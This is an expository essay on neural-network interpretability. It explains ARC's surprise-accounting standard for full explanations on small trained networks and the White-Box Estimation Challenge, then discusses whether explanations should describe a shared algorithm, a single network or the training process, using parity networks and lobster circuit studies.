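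ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight yes-or-no inputs. It looks random, but it outputs "yes" on all 256 possible inputs.

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR, which usually outputs "yes" | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
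| The bottom half always gives the opposite of the top half | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

The last explanation proves that the circuit's output is always "yes", since one of two opposite answers is always "yes" and the OR gate needs only one. We can't expect a better explanation of this circuit, because its designer chose the top half at random and then derived the bottom half from it, which fixed 23 details that could have been different.

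For a trained network, ARC compares the total surprise with the bits of optimisation used to select the model. If only one in 2^40 random settings of the weights would perform as well as the trained one, training supplied roughly 40 bits. An explanation with no more surprise than that counts as full understanding, because training accounts for every coincidence in it. A lookup table can meet this standard for a network that has only memorised facts, but if the network has learned a rule, an explanation based on the rule should have less surprise.

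### Forty bits for ten parameters

AlgZoo is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. In the family that ARC has studied most, each network reads a list of numbers one at a time and outputs the position of the second-largest. The smallest of the three networks that ARC describes has 10 parameters and two hidden units. It reads only two numbers, so its task is to find the smaller one, and it makes about one error in 13,000 inputs.

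ARC also built by hand a version that makes no errors. After it reads *x*₀, its two units hold ReLU(*x*₀) and ReLU(−*x*₀). After it reads *x*₁, they hold ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₀) and ReLU(*x*₀ − *x*₁), and whichever is positive determines the answer. On the list (3, 1), the units go from 3 and 0 to 0 and 2. The second unit is positive, so the first number is larger and the network picks the second position.

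The trained network works in nearly the same way, but its weights are less tidy. Let *Δ* be the second position's score minus the first's, which should be positive whenever *x*₀ is larger. On a graph of *x*₀ against *x*₁, the plane divides into six wedges, and in each wedge

*Δ* = *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁,

where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive numbers that differ from wedge to wedge. The explanation then goes as follows:

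1. Rescale the units so that their weights from the input are +1 and −1. The network computes the same function as before, so this costs nothing.
2. Check the signs of all 10 parameters, and whether each of the four weights between hidden units is larger or smaller than 1 in size. These 14 yes-or-no checks cost 14 bits and determine how the wedges are arranged.
3. Four wedges lie entirely on one side of the line *x*₀ = *x*₁. In each, check which of *a*₀ and *a*₁ is larger. This costs 4 bits.
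4. The other two wedges contain the line, so the network can be right on both sides of it only if *a*₀ and *a*₁ are almost equal. They agree to within about 1 part in 2^11 in both wedges, which costs 11 bits each, or 22 in all.

The total is 14 + 4 + 22 = 40 bits. Almost no surprise remains, because the explanation also predicts the error rate. The network is wrong only in the thin slivers between the line *x*₀ = *x*₁ and the line where *Δ* is zero. These slivers cover about 1/(2π × 2^11) of the plane, or 1 part in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate.

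The four comparisons seem unnecessary, because only one unit is active in each of the four wedges in step 3, and the signs of its output weights already determine whether *Δ* is positive. Omitting the comparisons would reduce the total to 36 bits. The surprise total therefore measures a particular explanation, and a high total may mean only that nobody has found a better one.

ARC did not measure the amount of optimisation in training. It writes that 40 bits "plausibly matches" this amount, because training probably had to make the coefficients in step 4 almost equal. The only firm limit it mentions is the number of bits needed to store the weights, which can be far higher.

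Checking wedges one by one also works only in very small networks, because the number of wedges grows exponentially with depth. In a much deeper network, the surprise would far exceed the amount of information the weights could hold.

### Where the understanding stops

The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries between its parts to reduce the number of separate checks. The resulting estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands the network, though it is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one. The researchers used their analysis to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

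With 432 parameters, the explanation breaks down. This network has 16 hidden units, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found approximate formulas for five of the units. The table describes what each holds after the network has read a number, and gives its value after the list 2, 5, 3. (In these formulas, any negative maximum counts as zero.)

| Unit | Approximate content | After 2, 5, 3 |
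|---|---|---|
| 2 | The largest number before the latest one | 5 |
| 4 | How far the latest number exceeds that | 0 |
| 7 | How far the latest number falls short of the largest so far | 2 |
| 6 | The same, ignoring the second-latest number | 0 |
| 1 | The same, ignoring the third-latest number | 2 |

Units 6 and 7 differ here because the second-latest number, 5, is the largest. Ignoring a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest, which the network has to find. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But that network needs 22 hidden units, and most of the trained network's 16 units have no known counterpart in it. The formulas for five of the trained network's units are approximations, and ARC has not traced their errors through the network. The other 11 units mostly have dense connections.

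ARC calls this result incomplete because it does not lead to an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. Someone who knew the five formulas could not deduce that the network is right 95.3% of the time rather than, say, 85%. The result would still be respectable by the usual standards of circuit research.

ARC's easier standard is that the mechanistic estimate should match random sampling, with a squared error no larger than sampling's for the same amount of computation. This is still demanding, because testing the 432-parameter network on 10,000 random inputs gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on this network or on most of the larger ones in AlgZoo, and expects full understanding to be harder still.

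### Why one network is not enough

A method can get the right answer for a single network by luck. For this network, a method that always outputs 95% is off by only 0.3 points, and sampling would need about 5,000 inputs to do as well. ARC therefore judges a method by its average squared error over many networks. It is better to get these networks by retraining from different seeds, and AlgZoo includes five more networks of this design for that purpose. Adding noise to one network's weights takes less compute, but the noise must be large enough to change the network's accuracy substantially. In both cases, a fixed guess will have a large average error if the accuracies vary enough.

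Testing on noisy copies of a network takes fewer resources than testing on retrained networks, but it is a weaker test, at least for questions about training runs. A new seed may produce a different mechanism, whereas the noisy copies are all damaged versions of the same one. A method tailored to the five known units could do well on the copies and fail on a retrained network.

ARC has also stated the goal in a form that covers every seed. While a training algorithm produces a network, an explaining algorithm with a similar budget watches the process and writes an explanation of that network. An estimator then uses the explanation. If the estimator may take as long as 1/*ε*² runs of the network, its squared error should satisfy

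average of (estimate − true value)² ≤ *ε*² × average variance of the network's output,

which is what sampling achieves in the same time. The averages run over seeds, so the explanation can be different for each training run, as long as the same two algorithms work for all of them. They also run over randomly chosen questions about the network, since otherwise the explanation could simply contain the answer.

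### What came of the challenges

When it released AlgZoo, ARC challenged other researchers to find a method that matches sampling on the 432-parameter network. By 12 November 2026, ARC had not announced a solution on its blog.

It had meanwhile turned to networks with random weights, which have no learned structure to find. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of such networks over normally distributed inputs. They calculated how each layer changes the distribution of activations, instead of running inputs through the network. They described each distribution by its *cumulants*. The first cumulants are the means, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a normal distribution. Keeping more cumulants gives a better estimate in a wide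 enough network but takes more computation.

In networks with 256 units per layer, their best methods beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The methods did particularly well on rare events, which matter most to ARC because a catastrophic failure might never appear in a sample. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, one method estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1 in 5,695 with a relative error below 30%. However, Wu and colleagues have no good guarantees for trained networks. They suggest separating the weights into a structured part, which training has selected, and a random remainder, but leave this to future work.

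The White-Box Estimation Challenge, which ARC ran with the competition platform AIcrowd, invited anyone to improve on these methods. The challenge excluded trained networks because, ARC explained, good estimates for them are hard to design "even for tiny models". AIcrowd allowed any method, including sampling, and planned to rank the final entries on networks that no contestant had seen. ARC expected the best possible methods to use no sampling.

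Sampling did better than ARC had hoped. The networks had 8 hidden layers in the warm-up round and 32 in Phase 1. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best Phase 1 methods tended to be variations of sampling. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), which describes a Phase 1 entry, shows how little a good estimate can depend on the network. The entry ran every network on the same fixed set of well-spaced inputs and scored 4.2 times better than ordinary random sampling.

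For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep to make cumulant-based methods more competitive. During that phase, 504aldo's *Everything we tried* described a cumulant method then ranked about tenth. Even if such a method won, that would be limited evidence that mechanistic estimates can handle deep networks, because the organisers had changed the networks to favour cumulant methods.

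AIcrowd was still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries when it launched Phase 2. Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026, and one contestant said the winners would be announced on 15 November. As of 12 November, ARC had not posted results from either phase on its blog.

In a June 2026 overview of ARC's research, one of its researchers writes that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic" and does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate. The researcher calls continued failure to understand such a case a potential "huge red flag".

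### Whether people need to understand the explanation

ARC expects that even a successful explanation of a large network could be as big and incomprehensible as the network itself, because it would be written for an algorithm to read. ARC describes its aim as full, algorithmic understanding, in contrast to the partial, human understanding that most interpretability research seeks. In *AlgZoo*, ARC accepts that its approach is best described as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

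People don't need a readable explanation to find out how often a network will fail, or to train it to fail less. An accurate number is enough. But they have to specify the quantity and the kind of inputs in advance, and they can't use an unreadable explanation to discover questions they hadn't thought of. Nor can they use it to judge whether the network reaches its answers for acceptable reasons. ARC hopes that an algorithm could eventually detect answers produced by the wrong mechanism, but the same June overview reports that nobody has formulated this as a well-defined conjecture.

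A readable explanation can hide how much is missing. The formulas for five units of the 432-parameter network are easy to follow and match what the task requires, so a reader might conclude that the network is nearly understood. Requiring an estimate shows how much the formulas leave out. ARC's standard is therefore a useful test of completeness, even for researchers who want explanations that people can read, though the name "full understanding" is misleading if nobody understands the result.

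The standard also doesn't require a unique explanation. Two quite different accounts of a network could both count as full, as long as each has no more surprise than training can explain.

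## What kind of explanation could hold for every training run

He, Wu and colleagues trained 30 parity networks from different seeds. Two of them, A and B, answer every six-digit string correctly, but two units are enough to carry the running parity in A, while B requires three. An explanation that holds for both would have to describe either a shared algorithm or the training process that produced them. Researchers could also explain each network separately, or accept different explanations for different purposes.

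### The shared algorithm

Marr and Poggio, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, proposed studying the nervous system at four nearly independent levels, from the nature of the computation down to the hardware. In a 1982 book, Marr used three levels, which fit the parity networks like this:

| Level | Networks A and B |
|---|---|
| Computation | Report whether the number of 1s is odd |
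| Algorithm | Remember "odd" or "even", and switch at every 1 |
| Implementation | Two units in A, three in B |

Only the last row differs, so an explanation at either of the upper levels could hold for both networks.

Philosophers call this *multiple realisation*, meaning that different physical systems can have the same higher-level property. Hilary Putnam used the idea to argue against identifying each kind of mental state with one kind of physical state. If several physical kinds can realise a mental kind, it can't be identical to any one of them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Multiple Realizability*). In 1974, Jerry Fodor added that reductionism demands too much of theories in fields such as psychology and economics. For example, an economic law about payments can cover both coins and bank transfers, although they have little in common physically.

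According to *Multiple Realizability* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, early critics replied that the different realisations may have something in common, and more recent critics doubt that multiple realisation is as widespread as assumed. With neural networks, researchers can look for the common property. The two units in A might together carry the parity along a single direction in activation space, and the three units in B might do the same. The networks would then be more alike than their unit counts suggest.

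A shared algorithm is also harder to establish than the table implies. A network could count the 1s and then check whether the total is odd. Units that held a count would also pass He and colleagues' replacement test, so A and B might use different algorithms. Marr and Poggio expected the choice of algorithm to depend on the problem and the available mechanisms. The problem and mechanisms stay the same when only the seed changes, yet the seed had some effect on whether the networks trained to classify strings of parentheses counted the symbols or checked their nesting.

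A description that fits every run may only restate what we wanted to explain, as "the network reports parity" does. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, call this the "Re-description Fallacy". Their example is the statement that a language model predicts the next token or multiplies matrices, which is true but can't settle a dispute about its causal mechanisms. The abstract account of modular addition has a milder form of this problem, since it covers both Clock and Pizza networks but doesn't distinguish how each fails after an edit.

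An explanation can be abstract and still have content. Boone and Piccinini argue in *Mechanistic Abstraction* that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation leaves out some detail. "Some set of units stores the parity, and each 1 reverses it" is abstract, but it predicts that copying those units' values from another string will change the answer in a particular way. This is a claim about a mechanism, and it can hold for both A and B without specifying the number of units.

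Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, argue that a scientific theory should describe mechanisms at a level where they stay the same across training runs. They acknowledge that even high-level mechanisms vary in some settings. In those cases, the only description that fits every run may be one that restates the behaviour.

### One network at a time

Someone auditing a deployed model needs an explanation of that model. Knowing that most of the 30 parity networks need three units doesn't help A's auditor, because A isn't one of them. Biderman and colleagues accept that explaining why a model gave a particular output is useful for product assurance and compliance, but they consider such explanations scientifically limited.

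Philosophers have debated how much detail a mechanistic explanation should contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* describes "Salmon completeness", a standard that Craver and Kaplan proposed in 2020. Under this standard, a complete explanation describes all the parts, properties, activities and organisation relevant to the phenomenon, and nothing irrelevant. Irrelevant details don't make an explanation more complete, and an incomplete explanation can still be a good one, so the standard avoids critics' charge that philosophers of mechanism value detail for its own sake.

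Which facts are relevant depends on the question, and Craver and Kaplan treat a question as a contrast between two outcomes. The values of network A's two parity units are relevant if we ask why A answered "odd" rather than "even", but which units A uses is irrelevant if we ask why all 30 networks answer correctly rather than guessing. A complete answer to the second question could be much shorter than a complete description of A, so completeness is not in itself a reason to prefer explaining networks one at a time.

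Some philosophers deny that there is a fact of the matter about which components belong to a mechanism. The tiny XOR network supports their view, since each of 85 different circuits in it could do the task alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests treating completeness as relative, so that one explanation can be more complete than another even if nobody can define a fully complete one. This is a sensible way to compare two explanations of A, but an auditor can't use it to decide when to stop looking.

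Explaining each network separately also takes a lot of work, because researchers may have to start again after every retraining. The encyclopedia's distinction between mechanism schemas and mechanism sketches suggests a way to reduce that work. A *mechanism schema* is an abstract description that researchers can fill in for particular cases. For example, "DNA → RNA → protein" becomes an account of one gene when someone adds its sequence. A *mechanism sketch* has gaps that nobody can yet fill. The shared algorithm for parity could serve as a schema, with A's two units or B's three as the details. An auditor would still have to find those units but would know what to look for. ARC's formulas for five of the 16 units in its 432-parameter network are closer to a sketch, since most of the other units have no known role.

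### The training process

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on mechanistic explanation separates two questions about any capacity: how it works and how it came about. For example, we can ask how people store memories or how children develop the ability to do so. Most circuit research studies how a network works, while an explanation based on training describes how it came to work that way. The same training code produced A and B, so an explanation based on training applies to both.

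Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that we currently understand networks best through their architecture, their objective (the loss that training reduces), their learning rule and the source of their data. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights.

Lillicrap and Kording base this argument on how far a skill can be compressed into a few rules. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough for unbeatable play. Nobody knows a similarly short set of rules for Go, and any short list would leave out much that improves play. Lillicrap and Kording expect networks with broad, human-like abilities to be even harder to compress, because most of what such networks learn comes from a complicated world. They also reject a comparison with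 gases, which physicists can describe by a few quantities such as temperature. That description works because the atoms in a gas are interchangeable and carry little trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and keep traces of the animal's whole life.

They don't rule out a compact description of trained networks. A good one, they write, would let us build a powerful network directly, without training. Researchers have since done this by hand on a very small scale, for example with curve detectors and ARC's networks for finding the second-largest number. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, a 2020 review, likewise suggests that the weights of successful networks may share essential properties that nobody has yet identified. It also points out a weakness in the training explanation, which has to include the dataset and so is not compact at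 all.

Biderman and colleagues go further and argue that a science of AI must study training. They would measure progress by whether researchers can predict a model's properties from its training setup, intervene when a run is going wrong, and eventually design training to produce the properties they want.

One of their examples concerns neurons in image classifiers that respond to a single class, such as one kind of animal. In 2021 Leavitt and Morcos found that these neurons, which had seemed a promising way to interpret a network, damaged its performance. In 2023 Ranadive and others explained this by showing that the neurons were left over from early training. Someone who studied only the finished network could have mistaken them for an important part of how it recognises objects. The training history explains why the neurons are there, but measurements of performance had already cast doubt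 on their importance. The example therefore supports studying training as well as finished networks more strongly than it supports studying training instead of them.

Changing the course of training can also test whether one structure leads to another. Biderman and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and others on language models that suddenly developed an internal representation of syntax. The researchers changed when this representation developed and confirmed that it led to a later jump in grammatical ability. This result could apply to many runs, and no experiment on a single finished model could have established it.

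The main objection is that knowing the training process doesn't reveal what a particular run learned. Millière and Buckner write that staring at a language model's objective, architecture or parameters will not show how it performs its tasks. A and B have the same architecture, objective, data and learning rule, so a description of these can't explain why B needs a third unit. Adding the seed makes the description specific to one run, but we would usually still have to train the network and examine it. For modular addition, we can use theory to trace each neuron's frequency back to its initial weights, but only in simplified two-layer networks.

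It is hard to predict even something much simpler than a mechanism, such as which sequences a large model will memorise. Biderman and colleagues list as an open problem whether researchers can do this, given the model's dataset in a fixed order, without training the full model. Earlier attempts used smaller models and partly trained ones, but the researchers concluded that their method was insufficient.

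Biderman and colleagues reply to a more general version of this objection, that training is too random for useful theory, by pointing out that thermodynamics and genetics use statistics to study random processes. A theory of training might explain why most of the parity networks need three units and some need two, without predicting which networks will need two. But researchers have to be clear about whether they want to explain a distribution of runs or a single run. For instance, to find which training examples caused a behaviour, some methods in effect reshuffle the data and retrain, while others hold one run fixed. The answers can differ because data seen later in training has more influence. Biderman and colleagues report that papers often confuse the two questions.

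### Many circuits with the same rhythm

Trott points out that brains also differ from one individual to the next, but neuroscientists still make general claims about rodent or human brains by matching cells on properties such as gene expression and firing rate.

A well-studied example is the circuit that produces the pyloric rhythm in crabs and lobsters, in which groups of neurons fire in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, modeled a simplified version with three neurons and seven synapses. They used five versions each of two neurons and six of the third, for 150 combinations. They set each synapse to one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to dominate the receiving neuron. They simulated every combination of neurons and synapse strengths and compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters.

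| Requirement | Circuits that met it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Neurons fire in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 measured features of the rhythm are also in the lobsters' range | 452,516 | 2.2% |

Even under the strictest requirement, all 150 combinations of neurons could produce the rhythm, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength tested. But nearly all the working circuits shared a constraint: the seventh synapse was weak, as it is in the real circuit.

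Prinz and colleagues concluded that variation between animals may be an essential feature of nervous systems. They observed that averaging over animals, though often successful, treats this variation as experimental noise. An average can also describe a system that doesn't work. *Failure of averaging in the construction of a conductance-based neuron model* (2002) describes model neurons that each fire one spike per burst, but a neuron built from their average settings fires three. The working settings lie in a curved region, and their average falls outside it, much as the centre of a ring lies in the hole.

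The same thing can happen with artificial networks. Swapping the two hidden units in the small network from the opening section leaves its output at 17 on the input (1, 2). But if we average the weights of the original and swapped versions, both units get incoming weights of 2 and 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 0.5, and the output is 3. Matching the units before averaging solves the problem here, but it would not have helped with the model neurons, whose settings already corresponded to one another. Averages of circuit measurements can also mislead. The mean circuit size for the 30 parity networks is 2.7 units, but none of the networks has a circuit of that size.

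The lobster study is only indirect evidence about real animals. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of simulated circuits is suitable for finding out how real ones are built. Prinz and colleagues called their models semi-realistic, but they also cited measurements in which the same electrical current in the same identified neuron differed severalfold in strength between animals. The 2.2% figure depends on which settings the researchers chose to simulate, so we can't use it to estimate how often animals use each solution. We also can't use it to estimate how often training would produce different circuits, because the researchers tried every combination of those settings instead of training the models.

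Later researchers have looked for general claims that allow for this variety. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports that the rhythm tolerates changes in the connections between neurons better than changes in the neurons themselves. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* describes a way to map all the settings of a 31-parameter model of a crab circuit that fit the data, and to show how one parameter can compensate for another. Such a map would describe every individual without averaging them, but we would still need measurements to find a particular animal on it. Measurements of ordinary activity may not be enough. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* points out that disturbing circuits can reveal differences that their normal output hides, as removing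 heads does in language models.

### Several explanations for different purposes

These approaches can be combined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Eric Hochstein that most explanations need several models of the same mechanism. Each model simplifies something different, so together they will contradict one another if we take them all literally. For the parity networks, the useful explanation depends on what someone wants to do:

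| Purpose | Useful explanation |
|---|---|
| Predict the answer to an ordinary string | Both networks report parity |
| Disable the behaviour in A | Two particular units carry the parity, along with any backups |
| Know what to expect from a new run | Two to four units carry it, most often three |
| Change what future runs learn | How the training setup affects the number of units |

Even when explanations serve different purposes, they can be wrong. The encyclopedia distinguishes an account of how a mechanism could work from one of how it does work, at least closely enough for the purpose. An account is false if the parts it describes could produce the behaviour but don't, however well it predicts the output. For example, one possible explanation is that A counts the 1s, which implies that its state after one 1 differs from its state after three. If A is in the same state after 100 as after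 111, it has not kept a count, and the explanation is wrong even though it gives the right answer for every string.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, try to make this standard precise. They accept that the quality of an explanation depends on the interpreter's goals and abilities, but they still require it to be faithful to the network. They start from a measure of total length:

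total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections needed to recover the network's behaviour.

A vague explanation is short but needs many corrections. Statisticians normally minimise the total, because they can't separate a model's errors from noise in the data. A trained network is fully known, so Gauderis and colleagues instead set a limit on the error and look for the simplest explanation within it. The limit applies to every component that the explanation covers. For each component *f*,

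distance between *f* and the version of *f* rebuilt from the explanation ≤ *ε*,

where *ε* is the largest error the interpreter will accept. Calling a component "a mathematical function" is true, but nobody could rebuild the component from that description, so it fails. This requirement excludes the emptiest descriptions that fit every run, while allowing the same component to have several good explanations.

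The interpreter also chooses *ε* and the inputs used to measure the distance. If *ε* is large enough, even a poor explanation passes. An explanation may pass on ordinary inputs but fail after an intervention. A claim that an explanation is faithful therefore means little unless the interpreter states these choices. Biderman and colleagues recommend testing explanations on unfamiliar inputs that preserve the proposed mechanism but remove possible shortcuts. They cite a 2021 study of the language model BERT, in which neurons seemed to represent simple concepts partly because the researchers had looked at a narrow range of text.
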